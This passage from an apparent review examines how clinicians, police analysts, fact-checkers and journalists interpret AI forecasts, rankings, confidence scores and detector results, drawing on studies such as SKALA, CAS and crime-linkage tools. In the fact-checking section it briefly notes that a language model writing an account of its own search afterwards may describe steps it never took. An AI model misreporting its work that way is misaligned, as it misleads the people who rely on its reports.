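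When the software records overrides, a clinician who wrongly overrides an alert leaves evidence against herself. If she follows a bad alert, she can at least say that she did what the system recommended. This gives her a reason to comply even when she has doubts, especially if her manager receives her rate of unresolved alerts. The pressure may have been useful at Penda, where most red alerts were sound and clinicians were ignoring too many of them. With a less accurate tool, the same pressure would lead clinicians to follow more bad advice.

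A hospital could reduce the problem by letting clinicians record a reason when they override an alert, and by reviewing the alerts they followed as well as those they rejected. A reviewer could then see that the officer rejected a tablet because her patient was vomiting. But recording reasons would add work only for clinicians who override alerts, and a typical visit in the Penda trial lasted only 11 minutes.

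## How police officers and analysts use AI outputs at work

In the police, analysts are often the people who work most closely with AI outputs, and the advice officers receive depends on how analysts interpret them. By the time a patrol officer drives to a street because of a burglary forecast, someone else has read the forecast, decided it was worth passing on, and perhaps rewritten it. The officer may never see the software. This differs from healthcare, where a clinician who doubts an alert can usually go back and examine the patient.

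### From the model to the patrol

Beer, Mindlin and colleagues describe in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* how forecasts from SKALA, the burglary forecasting system in North Rhine-Westphalia, reach patrol officers. At the start of each week, the team that built SKALA at the State Office for Criminal Investigations shares new forecasts for each residential quarter with the regional police agencies on a common platform. An analyst in each agency evaluates the forecasts and forwards them to operational units, whose officers should then patrol the risk areas more intensively.

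SKALA's forecasts come without explanations. Analysts who wanted one could read a list of frequently asked questions or contact the SKALA team. In early 2025, one of the researchers visited three police departments and watched four analysts work with that week's forecasts. A few weeks later, the analysts tried an explanation tool in sessions of about an hour and were told only to use it as they liked.

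The tool showed a map, the ten most important features for the chosen quarter, and a set of ready-made questions. An analyst could ask which features had mattered most, what would have changed the forecast, or how changing one feature alone would affect the result.

The analysts mostly liked the tool. It let them see crime counts and social data they had not had access to before, and two felt they understood the model better. A third thought the model was too complex to explain in ordinary language, and the fourth could not connect what the tool showed with their own idea of how SKALA worked.

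Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment with retired Dutch officers found no explanation format that noticeably improved appropriate trust. Beer and colleagues sat next to four analysts at work, so they could find out what made an explanation hard to use. They did not measure trust or decisions, and four analysts would have been too few for that.

### Features that don't match an analyst's categories

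Most of the ten features were statistics about past offences, such as how many had occurred within a certain distance and number of days, how concentrated they were, how much activity varied over time, and the length of the gaps between them. These are sensible inputs for a model because burglars often return to areas where they recently succeeded. But knowing that the average gap between offences was an important feature gives an analyst little to tell a patrol.

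As an example of a good explanation, one analyst said that a neighbourhood is unimportant because the people there have little money and can't afford watches, so they don't get burgled. This explanation is based on what burglars want. The same analyst thought that asking which features were important would be relevant only if the answers named factors that matter to operational units, such as the time of year. Others said that the time of day or the type of offence was missing. One wanted to know why a particular area was *not* on the list.

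Beer and colleagues conclude that analysts would find it easier to follow a meaningful narrative in concepts they already use. This is probably right, but the narrative also has to accurately describe how the model made its forecast. If the forecast depended on the number and spacing of recent burglaries, a story about watches would be easy to understand but wrong. A plausible story about who lives in an area could also do harm, because an officer might remember it long after that week's forecast had expired. A better explanation would describe the model's inputs in police terms, for example "three burglaries within 400 metres in the past ten days, all more than a month after the previous one".

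Some analysts struggled with the counterfactual explanations even when the vocabulary wasn't the problem. Beer and colleagues don't establish why, but one reason may be that some of the model's features depend on each other. Suppose a neighbourhood had three burglaries last week, two days apart, and the tool's explanation is that the model would have predicted no risk if the average gap had been nine days. Three burglaries with an average gap of nine days span more than two weeks, so they could not all have happened last week. Developers can rule out such impossible combinations, but they have to specify which features depend on each other.

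Counterfactuals are also most helpful when someone can act on them. A physician may be able to lower a patient's blood pressure after learning that this would change the patient's risk score, but the police can't change the dates of last month's burglaries.

### Explanations of a substitute model

Another possible cause of the strange counterfactuals is that the tool explained a substitute for SKALA's model. Compliance rules kept the researchers from accessing the original, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained the substitute on historical data and the original model's risk labels, reduced 120 features to ten, and merged two risk levels into one.

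The substitute was a poor copy because risk areas are rare, which makes them hard to learn. In some regions, it found 25% of the labelled risk areas, and about 63% of the areas it marked were right. In others, it found 51%, but only 22% of the areas it marked were right. An analyst who asked the tool about an area on SKALA's list might therefore get reasons from a model that would not have marked that area.

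Some of the tool's answers came from LIME, which added a second layer of approximation, so an analyst could be reading a simplified account of a simplified copy of the real model. Some doubt would remain even with access to the real model. Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol's Innovation Lab write in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* that no known explanation method is guaranteed to reflect fully how a model works. They still consider such methods the most promising way to make AI understandable to police, after better training in AI.

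Beer and colleagues consider the substitute model good enough for a first test of how analysts would use such a tool. They argue that the difficulty with statistical features would be the same with the deployed model, which seems right because the features are of the same kind. They are less sure about the counterfactuals. A police force would have to connect the tool to the deployed model before using it for real work.

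### Doubts that the forecast had hidden

The tool also showed analysts how uncertain the forecasts were. Beer and colleagues explain why this matters using a concept from the sociology of organisations, "uncertainty absorption". Someone who has to decide on incomplete information passes on the decision without mentioning the gaps in that information, so the next person can get on with her own work. If every unit passed on all its doubts, every other unit would have to repeat the analysis.

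A patrol planner who receives SKALA's list of risk areas doesn't have to ask how strong the evidence for each one is, but an analyst with the explanation tool can see that evidence. Suppose she finds that an area is listed because of two burglaries, and she knows that the man who committed them has since been arrested. If she forwards the forecast anyway, she can no longer say that she simply passed on what the State Office sent her. If she removes the area and a burglary follows, she is responsible for the decision to remove it.

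A laboratory experiment would be unlikely to reveal this drawback of explanations, because participants decide alone and nobody later asks them why. The drawback may be worth accepting, since the analyst in this example has information that the model lacks. But the police would need to decide what she may do with that information and who is responsible for the result. Beer and colleagues' evidence comes from four people in one German state, and the researchers did not observe what analysts did with the doubts. Three of the four said they would still need to contact the SKALA team to clear up difficulties. Another suggestion was to add a text field for sending the team questions.

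### Intelligence officers who replaced the forecasts

The Dutch police used people rather than software to explain crime forecasts, and those people eventually began to produce forecasts of their own. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2021) reports 31 months of fieldwork on the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which divides the country into small squares and colours those where it predicts a burglary, car theft or other common crime. Darker squares have a higher predicted probability of crime.

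Local police managers were supposed to use CAS forecasts to plan patrols, but they found the system foreign and rarely looked at the map. The job went to intelligence officers, back-office staff who had until then mostly searched databases for colleagues. Evaluators of an early test wanted the intelligence officers to update each forecast with local news, add information, and explain why the crime was likely. The data scientists who built CAS did not think the officers needed to know how it worked to do this.

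At first, the officers simply typed the forecasts into a document. For each station, they went through every time slot of the week for four types of crime, which took 168 selections. Managers found the lists too long and ignored them.

The officers then tried to explain the forecasts. They asked the data scientists how the model weighted last week against last year, and asked neighbourhood officers about locks, lighting and parking. They also wanted to know which variables had turned a square red, but they never got that information. "Even if it's only a top three, that's already something," one told the researchers. One officer admitted to guessing why a square was red and then looking for a recommendation to suit the guess.

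The officers had to justify forecasts they were given, just as the language model had to justify given verdicts on hotel reviews. Their reasons could still be useful to a manager if the locks in the area really were bad. But those reasons couldn't show whether the forecast was sound, because an officer who looks for problems in a neighbourhood will usually find some.

Many intelligence officers eventually trusted their own searches of police databases more than CAS and replaced its forecasts with alternatives. Managers followed their advice, so the officers gained influence from a system they had largely stopped using. Managers who thought they were following the algorithm could not easily tell that the advice now came from the officers.

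Waardenburg and colleagues attribute the officers' difficulty to the opacity of machine learning. This explains the difficulty only partly, because CAS used logistic regression, one of the easier methods to inspect. Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, so the data scientists could easily have listed the three largest contributions for each square. The individual weights may be misleading because many of the 47 variables overlap, but the data scientists could still have given the officers much more than a coloured square. They worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year.

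A list of the top three variables might not have satisfied the officers either. The variables included the time since the last burglary, the number of burglaries in the past two weeks, the average house price and the number of one-parent households. An officer would have learned that there had recently been burglaries nearby, which she could already look up. The SKALA analysts had a list of ten features and complained that they couldn't use anything in it.

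No one knows whether the officers' replacements were better than the forecasts. The officers knew about arrests and local troubles that were not in CAS, but people are also quick to see patterns in a handful of crimes. The police could have saved both versions each week and compared them with the crimes that followed, although patrols would have affected crime wherever they went.

### Berlin and Amsterdam

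Similar software can leave professionals with very different amounts of freedom. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), summarised in Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, compared how police in Berlin and Amsterdam rearranged their routines around predictive policing systems. They describe an "algorithmic cage" in Berlin, where the system strengthened control from above, and an "algorithmic colleague" in Amsterdam, where it left room for professional judgement.

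Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, use the Berlin case to describe the "algocracy", a type of organisation in which algorithms automate work that used to depend on professionals' trained judgement, such as deciding where a burglar is likely to strike next. Earlier information systems mostly sped up work that already followed fixed rules.

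Letting officers disagree with forecasts, as Amsterdam did, means they can correct bad ones but also ignore good ones. The Dutch intelligence officers studied by Waardenburg and colleagues also had room for judgement, and they used it to stop relying on the forecasts. The police therefore either lost the benefit of good forecasts or kept paying for a bad system that their own staff did not believe in. Under tighter control, more officers would follow the forecasts, right or wrong. The comparison between the two cities covers how the work was organised, not which city prevented more crime.

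### Checking a ranking of linked crimes

Analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency have an AI tool whose features are much closer to how they think. Their unit looks for serious sexual offences by strangers that the same person may have committed. There is often no forensic evidence, so analysts compare behaviour. They list what the offender did in one crime, the index offence, and search a database of about 37,000 cases for similar ones.

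A behaviour seen in two crimes is stronger evidence that they are linked if few offenders do it. Two unrelated crimes will both show a behaviour about a quarter of the time if half of all offenders do it, but only about once in 10,000 pairs if one offender in 100 does. An analyst has to consider both how consistent the behaviour is across the two crimes and how distinctive it is.

Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts using an AI tool on real cases. The tool ranked crimes by their probability of being linked to the index offence and showed the top 20. Five coloured cells beside each probability represented similarity in how the crimes were committed, distance between the locations, time between the crimes, difference in time of day, and difference in the victims' ages. A stronger colour meant a larger contribution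 to the score.

Analysts could also open a behaviour table that did not depend on the AI. It had a row for each crime and a column for each behaviour, sometimes more than 100 columns. Coloured cells marked the behaviours present in each crime. The unit had long made such tables by hand.

The analysts worked through up to three series of crimes, in 16 sessions that typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen, and the software recorded when they opened the table. Two researchers sat in the room and took notes, and the analysts filled in questionnaires after each session.

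They looked most often at the case identifier, the reference number for finding a crime in other databases, and next at distance and similarity in the way of offending. This fits how they worked, which was to pick a promising case from the ranking and then read about it on another screen. Woodhams and colleagues had hoped to see this, because looking at a reference number is a sign that someone is about to consult other evidence. The eye tracker covered only the screen with the ranking, so it couldn't record what people did with that evidence.

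Further down the list, the analysts stopped looking at the probabilities but kept checking distance and way of offending. These two cells were meant to explain the ranking, but the analysts seem to have used them as evidence. Crime-linkage analysts have always considered how far apart two crimes were, whereas a SKALA analyst can do little with the average gap between burglaries. Woodhams and colleagues infer that the explanation supports transparency, but their data show only that analysts looked at familiar information, which they might have done just as much if the AI had not used it.

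One analyst asked for a way to remove features that seemed irrelevant to a case, but hiding a feature from the display would not change the score. The analyst might believe she had corrected the ranking when she had only hidden part of the reason for it.

### Who opened the behaviour table

The analysts opened the behaviour table 279 times, 260 of them to compare the index offence with a single other crime. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the analysts frequently verified the AI's suggestions. But use varied between analysts. The table below shows how often each analyst opened the behaviour table, with the average minutes per opening in brackets.

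| Analyst | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 (0.6) | 24 (0.7) | 29 (0.7) |
| P2 | 19 (0.4) | 22 (0.3) | 20 (0.2) |
| P3 | 29 (2.7) | 22 (2.7) | 22 (4.1) |
| P4 | 4 (11.7) | 1 (0.3) | 1 (0.2) |
| P5 | 9 (0.7) | 11 (0.8) | did not take part |
| P6 | 38 (3.4) | 18 (4.0) | did not take part |

Two of the six analysts, P3 and P6, account for 77% of the total time. P2 opened the table often but for less than half a minute on average. P4 opened it once in the second session and once in the third, for 19 and 11 seconds. P4 may have checked the cases in another database instead, or may have accepted or dismissed the AI's ranking without much checking, but the clicks don't show which.

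Someone could leave the table open for a long time without reading it. P6 had it open for a total of 129 minutes in the first session, longer than a typical session, so it was probably in the background for some of that time.

Woodhams and colleagues report that the average time analysts kept the table open per visit fell by about a third after the first session, and suggest that growing familiarity was part of the reason. The individual figures don't support that explanation well. Between the first and second sessions, four of the six analysts kept the table open for as long as before or slightly longer. The average fell mainly because P4 stopped making long visits and P6 made fewer visits. P6 also missed the third session.

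Questionnaire ratings rose from one session to the next, but the rise is hard to interpret because two analysts are missing from the last session. Overall, the analysts found the tool easy to learn and use, but they disagreed about its usefulness, particularly about whether it made them more productive.

### An error the analysts noticed

One of the tool's displays was a radar plot, which has a spoke for each of the five features and shows how similar two crimes are on each. During the study, participants pointed out that the plot was wrong. A calculation error had produced false values, and the researchers discarded the results for this part of the tool.

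This unplanned event is some of the best evidence in the study that analysts were paying attention, since they could notice the mistake only by comparing the plot with something else. But a plot that contradicts the ranking beside it, or the facts of a case, is easier to catch than a plausible but wrong ranking. The radar plot was also the display meant to show how distinctive a similarity was compared with the rest of the database. The behaviour table shows that two crimes share a behaviour but not how rare it is, so the analysts had to judge rarity largely from experience.

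The study doesn't report how often analysts found a linked crime or how often they picked a wrong one, although the team could have done so. The researchers had made sure that each list of 20 included at least one crime that was really linked to the index offence, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. Without accuracy figures, we know that most analysts consulted other evidence, but not whether they reached better conclusions with the AI than without it. Because every list contained a true link, the study also couldn't show what analysts do when the AI has missed the series altogether.

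The agency developed the tool with the researchers and helped fund the study. Two of its staff co-wrote the paper, and the unit's managers reviewed the findings. Some participants commented on the underlying algorithm, but the researchers excluded these comments because the study was about usability, so the paper may leave out any doubts about the quality of the predictions. Most of the positive remarks it reports came from a single analyst each.

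### What investigators ask for

Some of the same researchers had earlier asked investigators what they would want from an AI system that hadn't been built yet. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from three teams at an unnamed UK agency. The investigators dealt with huge amounts of data, some of it distressing, and hoped a tool would reduce how much they had to review by hand.

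They wanted a short report with each output that summarised the reasons for it and listed a few key items to review. One suggested adding a confidence score and said the tool should show when an output was uncertain. Another would accept a slower tool if it was more accurate. Several insisted that a person must check the results and be able to decide without the AI. Two said ease of use mattered most.

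These are sensible requests, but the investigators were describing a system they had not used. One of them said he would have to use it himself before he could trust it. The evidence for each point is also thin. Nowack and colleagues extracted 827 requirements from their notes, many of which they can't publish, and some of the published ones rest on a single person's remark. The agency did not allow recordings, so the quotations also come from the interviewers' notes.

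Some of the requests conflict. To avoid missing a crime, the team trained several models to look for the same thing, but this can also produce more false positives, which one investigator had complained about in an existing tool. Suppose the system raises a flag whenever any of three models does, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, independently of the others. Together they would flag about 14%, so an investigator would have to check around 1,400 of every 10,000 harmless items instead of 500. Every extra check also means more of the manual work, and perhaps more of the distressing material, that the system was supposed to spare investigators.

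Dutch police staff who already used an AI tool had somewhat different priorities. Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, studied users of a text classifier, software that sorts documents into categories. These users needed explanations to be easy to use and helpful for the task, and cared less about whether they made the model understandable. The paper lists the Netherlands Police as one of its funders.

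The SKALA analysts, by contrast, complained that they couldn't understand the features, but they also judged information by its relevance to their own work and tended to leave what was "scientific" to the State Office. In both places, police staff seem to have wanted an explanation that would help them with the next step. For someone sorting reports, a useful explanation might be a highlighted sentence that shows at once whether a document is worth opening, even if it reveals little about how the classifier works.

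### Records that nobody opens

A sorting tool can also influence police work without anyone accepting its advice. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a police model that moves the most important records to the top, based on what staff have previously found relevant. It shows the reasons for its assessment of a record, and staff can switch off its suggestions. According to the register, the model only helps with sorting, and the officer decides which records to review.

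When an officer has more records than she has time to read, the model's ranking largely determines which ones she sees. If 50 of 1,000 records are important and the model puts 45 of them in the first 200, an officer who reads only those 200 will see 45 important records, compared with about ten in a random 200. But she never sees the other five, so she neither accepts nor rejects the model's assessment of them, and a log of overrides would not include them. Explanations can't help her find them either, because they come with records she doesn't open.

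Retraining could make the problem worse. The police regularly retrain the model to keep it current. If they use the records that staff have opened and marked as relevant, types of cases that the model ranks low will rarely be marked and may continue to rank low. The register doesn't show whether the police guard against this. Staff could occasionally read a random sample from the bottom of the list, which would also let them estimate how many relevant records they were missing.

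## How journalists and fact-checkers use AI outputs

Fact-checkers can let software suggest where to look, but the article they publish must show readers how they reached the verdict, and some of those readers will want it to be wrong. Crime analysts, by contrast, can follow up a link between crimes that software suggested without explaining the suggestion to the public, because the investigation will produce its own evidence.

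Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists in June and July 2024 to find out what explanations they need from AI tools. They came from five continents, though three worked in Poland, and had between two and twelve years of experience. Each described a claim they had recently checked, the tools they used and what they wanted to know about those tools. Ten people are too few to show how common any practice is, but because they gave their reasons, the study is good evidence about where an AI output stops being useful to them.

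To illustrate the steps of their work, suppose a candidate for mayor says in a televised debate, "Accidents on Harbour Road are up 100% since the cycle lane opened."

### Choosing a claim

Fact-checkers find claims in trending posts, tips from the public and editorial meetings. Six of the ten fact-checkers also used AI tools that scan social media or live debates and pick out statements worth checking. They liked these tools, and most gave little thought to how the tools worked. A poor suggestion takes a few seconds to dismiss, and a claim that one tool misses may still reach them through another source.

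Some users formed their own theories of how the tools worked anyway. A Nigerian journalist noticed that a tool from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact often picked out sentences containing figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". If he is right, the tool would flag the sentence about Harbour Road. It might miss "The council knew the lane was dangerous and built it anyway", which is a more serious accusation but contains no figure. A fact-checker who knows this can leave the figures to the software and listen for accusations herself. A general note on what the tool tends to miss would probably help her more than an explanation of each flag.

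Warren and colleagues think explanations may matter less at this step than being able to combine several tools and having tools that work in the fact-checker's own language. Cost is another obstacle. The Nigerian journalist's organisation couldn't afford the premium features of some debate-monitoring tools and relied on free ones.

### Finding evidence

The interviewees saw finding evidence as the core of their work. They used AI tools to estimate where a photograph was taken, detect automated accounts and search long documents. Six described bad experiences when they asked chatbots to find the evidence itself. A Ukrainian journalist, for example, asked ChatGPT about Ukrainian public figures and got wrong answers. Chatbots have improved since then, and many now search the web and link to their sources, which makes their answers easier to check, but the answers still need checking. An American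 journalist said she would still open every source to make sure it supported what the AI had written.

A more basic problem is that fact-checkers want primary sources, such as official statistics, court documents or the original video, while automated fact-checking systems mostly rely on news articles, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks. This is partly because software can process these more easily. These systems have also performed poorly. Warren and colleagues cite a test in which professional journalists found that one tool had classified only 59% of claims correctly, and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant.

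In the Harbour Road case, a system might retrieve an article in the local paper, which reports that accidents rose from six in 2023 to twelve in 2024. The article is accurate and supports the candidate. A fact-checker who goes to the police records and the council's notices would find more:

| Year | Accidents | Months the road was open | Accidents per open month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 12 | 0.9 |
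| 2022 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2024 (with cycle lane) | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |

The council had closed the road for seven months in 2023 to build the lane. The candidate's figure is right, but it compares a full year with five months of traffic. Accidents in 2024 were back at their earlier level. (They were slightly rarer per open month than in 2023, but the numbers are far too small to credit the cycle lane with that.)

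To catch this, the fact-checker needs to know what the system searched. The interviewees wanted to see which sources a tool had checked, how it had searched them, and why it had treated a document as relevant. If she can see that the system searched only for "Harbour Road accidents 2023 2024", she can tell that it probably missed the closure. The system should also report what it failed to find. Fact-checkers phone an official or an academic when they can't find the information they need, and if she knew that the system had found no monthly figures, she would know what to ask for.

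Much of this information is easier to provide than a heatmap or a feature score, because ordinary software can store an exact list of the search terms used and the documents opened. The display has to show that stored record. If a language model instead writes an account of its search afterwards, it may describe steps it never took. The American journalist raised this worry and said she would have to be very confident in a tool before using such an account.

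### Why a confidence score is of little use for the verdict

Suppose the system reads the newspaper article and returns "True, 87% confidence". The fact-checker can do very little with this.

The label "True" covers both the statement that recorded accidents doubled, which is true, and the suggestion that the cycle lane made the road more dangerous, which the records don't support. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that many of the claims they deal with are partly true in this way. Some fact-checking organisations therefore publish a verdict of one or more sentences instead of a label. A confidence percentage attached to "True" doesn't show which of the two statements it applies to.

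The percentage also measures the model's certainty, not the quality of the evidence. One Polish interviewee asked how a confidence of 65 differed from one of 74. Another said that a 70% score with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He would have welcomed a reason for the missing 30%, such as that the data came from a scientist with many retracted papers. He would then know which source to replace, which he couldn't learn from the percentage alone.

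Even if the 87% score were perfectly calibrated, a fact-checker who published 100 verdicts with that score would make about 13 mistakes without knowing which they were. A physician often has to act on such a probability because the patient needs treatment now. A fact-checker can usually keep looking or drop the claim, as several interviewees had done when they couldn't settle one. She also has to persuade readers who have no reason to trust the system and can't check its score the way they could check twelve accidents in a police database.

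A more useful output for Harbour Road would be "Police records show six accidents in 2023 and twelve in 2024. The search found no sources on changes to the road in those years." The fact-checker can verify the first sentence in a minute and start looking into whether the road changed.

The interviewees also wanted to know who had built a tool and what data it had learned from. Seven of the ten said this information was essential for deciding when to rely on the tool. For example, the Nigerian journalist had found that speech tools didn't understand his accent, and he would have expected this problem if he had known that a developer had used few African recordings.

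### Publishing the steps

A fact-check has to let readers retrace the work. One Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, what to click and which page to search for. An article on Harbour Road would link to the police records, say which filters to set, and link to the council's closure notice.

Three interviewees preferred free or open-source AI tools for fact-checking because readers could then run the same check themselves. A paid deepfake detector might be more accurate, but readers would have to take its result on trust. A free tool may still be wrong, though, and readers who repeat the check may then get the same wrong answer.

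Published fact-checks are also a misleading model for an AI's explanation. The interviewees said that research is often chaotic and that they tidy it into a logical sequence for the reader. A system that imitates the finished article will do the same and leave out searches that found nothing. Readers may not miss those searches, but the fact-checker needs them to judge whether the system looked in the right places.

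The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe how the model works. Three would accept one that didn't, as long as it was easy to understand and show to readers. One of them, in Poland, wanted timestamps marking where a video showed signs of manipulation. If the speaker's lips are visibly out of sync with the sound at that moment, readers can see the flaw, and it hardly matters what the model responded to. But if the model had reacted to a compression error, the fact-checker would be showing readers an ordinary frame as evidence of manipulation.

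At this last step, AI mostly helped with language. Five interviewees whose first language wasn't English used chatbots for tasks such as polishing, summarising or editing their articles. One had ChatGPT write scripts for video versions.

### Deepfake detectors in a role-play

Fact-checkers were sceptical of AI verdicts on claims in general, but felt they needed AI to recognise AI-generated media. They upload a file to a detector and get a verdict, often with a percentage. Sohrawardi, Hickerson and colleagues used a role-play to study how journalists handle such results, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024).

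Researchers gave 24 US journalists breaking-news scenarios with videos that might be fake. The journalists chose how to check each video and could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for the press. The format came from Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what they want to do and a game master tells them what happens. Because the journalists chose their own steps, the researchers could see when they sought a DeFake score as well as how they used it. In South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, the first reporter to try the game describes playing it over a video call, with a story that would have been major news if true.

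Most journalists started with traditional checks, such as contacting sources they knew. They turned to the detector when those checks ran into obstacles, including a lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

Turning to the detector late is probably a good habit, because its flags are more reliable once other checks have cleared the easy cases. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. If a newsroom runs it on 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake, it will flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine videos, so about two out of three flags will be wrong. If reporters instead use it only on the 100 videos that other checks have left in doubt, and half of those are fake, it will flag 45 fakes and five genuine videos, so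 nine out of ten flags will be right.

The advantage would be smaller in practice. Videos that remain in doubt often have no known source and poor picture quality, and Sohrawardi warns that poor lighting and heavy compression make detectors less accurate. He wants developers to describe the conditions in which their tools work best and worst. A reporter could use this global explanation before uploading a video. For example, a dark clip that has passed through several messaging apps is poorly suited to a detector, regardless of the percentage it returns.

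The finding about first impressions needs some care, because a detector's agreement can be real evidence. An Indian fact-checker in Warren and colleagues' study was about 50% sure that something was AI-generated, and the tool's agreement made him more sure. The danger is that a reporter stops checking once the tool agrees with her. If she no longer phones the person in the video, she has replaced her strongest check with a weaker one. She is more likely to call if the score contradicts her impression.

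As a safeguard, five of the fact-checkers also checked in other ways, often by running the same file through several detectors. Disagreement between detectors is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if developers trained them on similar fakes, because they will then tend to miss the same new ones. A fact-checker can also usually find a detector that confirms her suspicion if she keeps trying different ones.

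The role-play is better evidence about how journalists work than about how often detectors mislead them. "A few" of 24 participants is too imprecise to give a rate, and nobody's reputation depended on the outcome. The researchers still advised holding back detection technology until journalists better understand its limits.

### Comparisons of detectors

Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* describes a February 2024 test by two researchers at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. They tried several detection tools popular with journalists, including Hive Moderation and Deepware Scanner. They considered the tools a "great starting point" for verification, particularly alongside other methods, but found the results hard to interpret. Fakes and detectors have changed a great deal since then, so the test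 is a poor guide to which tool is reliable now. Bare scores are probably still hard to interpret, because the difficulty comes from the form of the output.

The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes newsroom verification as combining a detector's score with checks on who posted the file first, how it spread, what its metadata shows, and whether the sound, lip movements and lighting are consistent. It also recommends provenance systems such as Content Credentials, which attach a record of origin to a file. These suit fact-checkers' need for traceable evidence because readers can inspect the record without trusting a detector's percentage. However, many genuine videos have no such record, so a missing record doesn't prove that a video is fake.

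Bendahan Bitton, Ötting and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 journalists and media experts for *Implications of deepfake technology for journalistic practice* and found that deepfakes change the skills journalists need for verification. They emphasise data literacy, which seems right for anyone who has to interpret a detector's score. However, neither the interviews nor the comparison of detectors measured whether journalists with a detector publish fewer fakes.

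### Tools that suggest story leads

Other AI tools help journalists decide what to report on. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews 209 publications and other records on AI in journalism. Drawing on work by Nishal and Diakopoulos, it describes systems that look for unusual patterns in data and rank them by predicted news value. One example is Reuters Tracer, which was designed to detect news events on Twitter. The review classes such tools as successfully piloted and in use, but this does not show whether they help reporters choose better stories.

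A tool that ranks leads can suggest many bad ones, because unusual numbers are common when a system looks at enough of them. Suppose it follows 12 monthly figures, such as burglaries and rents, in each of 400 towns, and flags any change that would occur by chance only once in 100 times. It examines 4,800 figures a month, so it will produce about 48 leads even if nothing is going on. A bad lead seems to do little harm, like a bad suggestion in a list of claims to check. But each of these leads will look striking by itself, and a reporter with an hour to fill a page may find a plausible cause for any of them.

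An explanation that "burglaries rose sharply" would make this worse. The reporter needs the counts behind the change, because a rise of 200% may mean three burglaries instead of one. She also needs the counts from earlier months and to know roughly how many other figures the system examined. With this information, she can discard most of the 48 leads before she phones anyone.

### AI-supported reporting in local newsrooms

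Local papers might benefit most from such tools because they have few staff and rarely employ data specialists. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany who covered subjects such as politics, health and education. During the interviews, the researchers showed the journalists videos of two prototypes that automate the processing of online data, to find out what they would want from such a system.

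The journalists used AI mainly to help with text and rarely worked with digital data. They knew little about what AI could do, but were willing to use it to process data and find stories. They also hoped it would take over repetitive tasks and leave more time for research and stories about people. They were reacting to a video of a prototype and had not had to handle 48 leads from it on a busy afternoon, so their willingness is weak evidence of how they would treat its output after a month of use.

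According to earlier research that Cifliku and Heuer cite, journalists often receive statistics in polished form, from press releases or academic studies, and rarely evaluate them independently. They may treat an AI's summary of a dataset the same way. For example, a journalist would be unlikely to consider how many burglaries a percentage was based on unless the display showed the number.

But local journalists have knowledge that the software lacks. A reporter who had sat in traffic because of the roadworks on Harbour Road would immediately doubt the candidate's comparison, while a system with only the accident figures could not take the roadworks into account. Cifliku and Heuer recommend designs that interpret data in its local context and leave journalists in charge of verifying it. A tool could, for example, present a change as a question ("Was anything different about this road in 2023?")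 and let the reporter answer before it drafts a story.

### Familiar tools and familiar prose

Sorrentino and colleagues report that journalists often prefer familiar tools such as Google to in-house verification tools, which can be hard to learn or fit badly into editorial routines. This finding comes from a single 2023 study by Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues, so the evidence is weaker than its inclusion in a large review might suggest.

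Habit may not be the only reason journalists use search engines rather than specialised tools. A search engine takes the journalist straight to a source and lets a reader roughly repeat the search, while a specialised tool that returns a verdict does neither. *DMINR* (2022), which reports interviews with 14 journalists in six large UK newsrooms, similarly recommends that a tool support open-ended searching and show background documents. It also concludes that journalists would trust the tool more if the information came from specific, known sources.

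It also helps when a tool fits into journalists' existing routines. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes an assistant that brings several kinds of analysis together in the browser, where a journalist can submit a link without learning a separate program. A panel of journalists and fact-checkers helped design the assistant, which is part of a plugin with over 140,000 active users. Sorrentino and colleagues list what seems to be the same plugin among tools with limited adoption in newsrooms. Both can be right, since anyone can install a browser plugin and many of its users may not be journalists.

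Sorrentino and colleagues are more worried about AI that matches a news organisation's style too closely. Language models can imitate many features of that style, including vocabulary and the order in which information is presented. In a newsroom, prose in the house style usually means that an editor has already worked on the text. An AI draft can look the same without anyone having checked its facts, so a hurried journalist may read it as lightly as an edited article. The prose itself acts as the display here, and it can mislead journalists about the draft's reliability in the same way as a badly calibrated confidence score.

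When an AI model gives written reasons for a draft, it might say that its choice of sources "ensures balance" or that its angle serves the public interest. Such a statement sounds like an editorial judgement, and a journalist could later cite it as evidence of diligence, although it doesn't document how the model chose anything. The journalist could check a more concrete statement, for example that the draft quotes two council members and no residents.

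Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that editorial authority is gradually moving from journalists to language models, because the model's first draft shapes what comes after it. This mechanism is plausible, and newsrooms under pressure have a strong incentive to accept a usable draft. But the researchers built their theory by reviewing existing research, much of it about how people respond to computers in general, and didn't measure how often journalists change or reject AI drafts.

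### Experiments with working journalists

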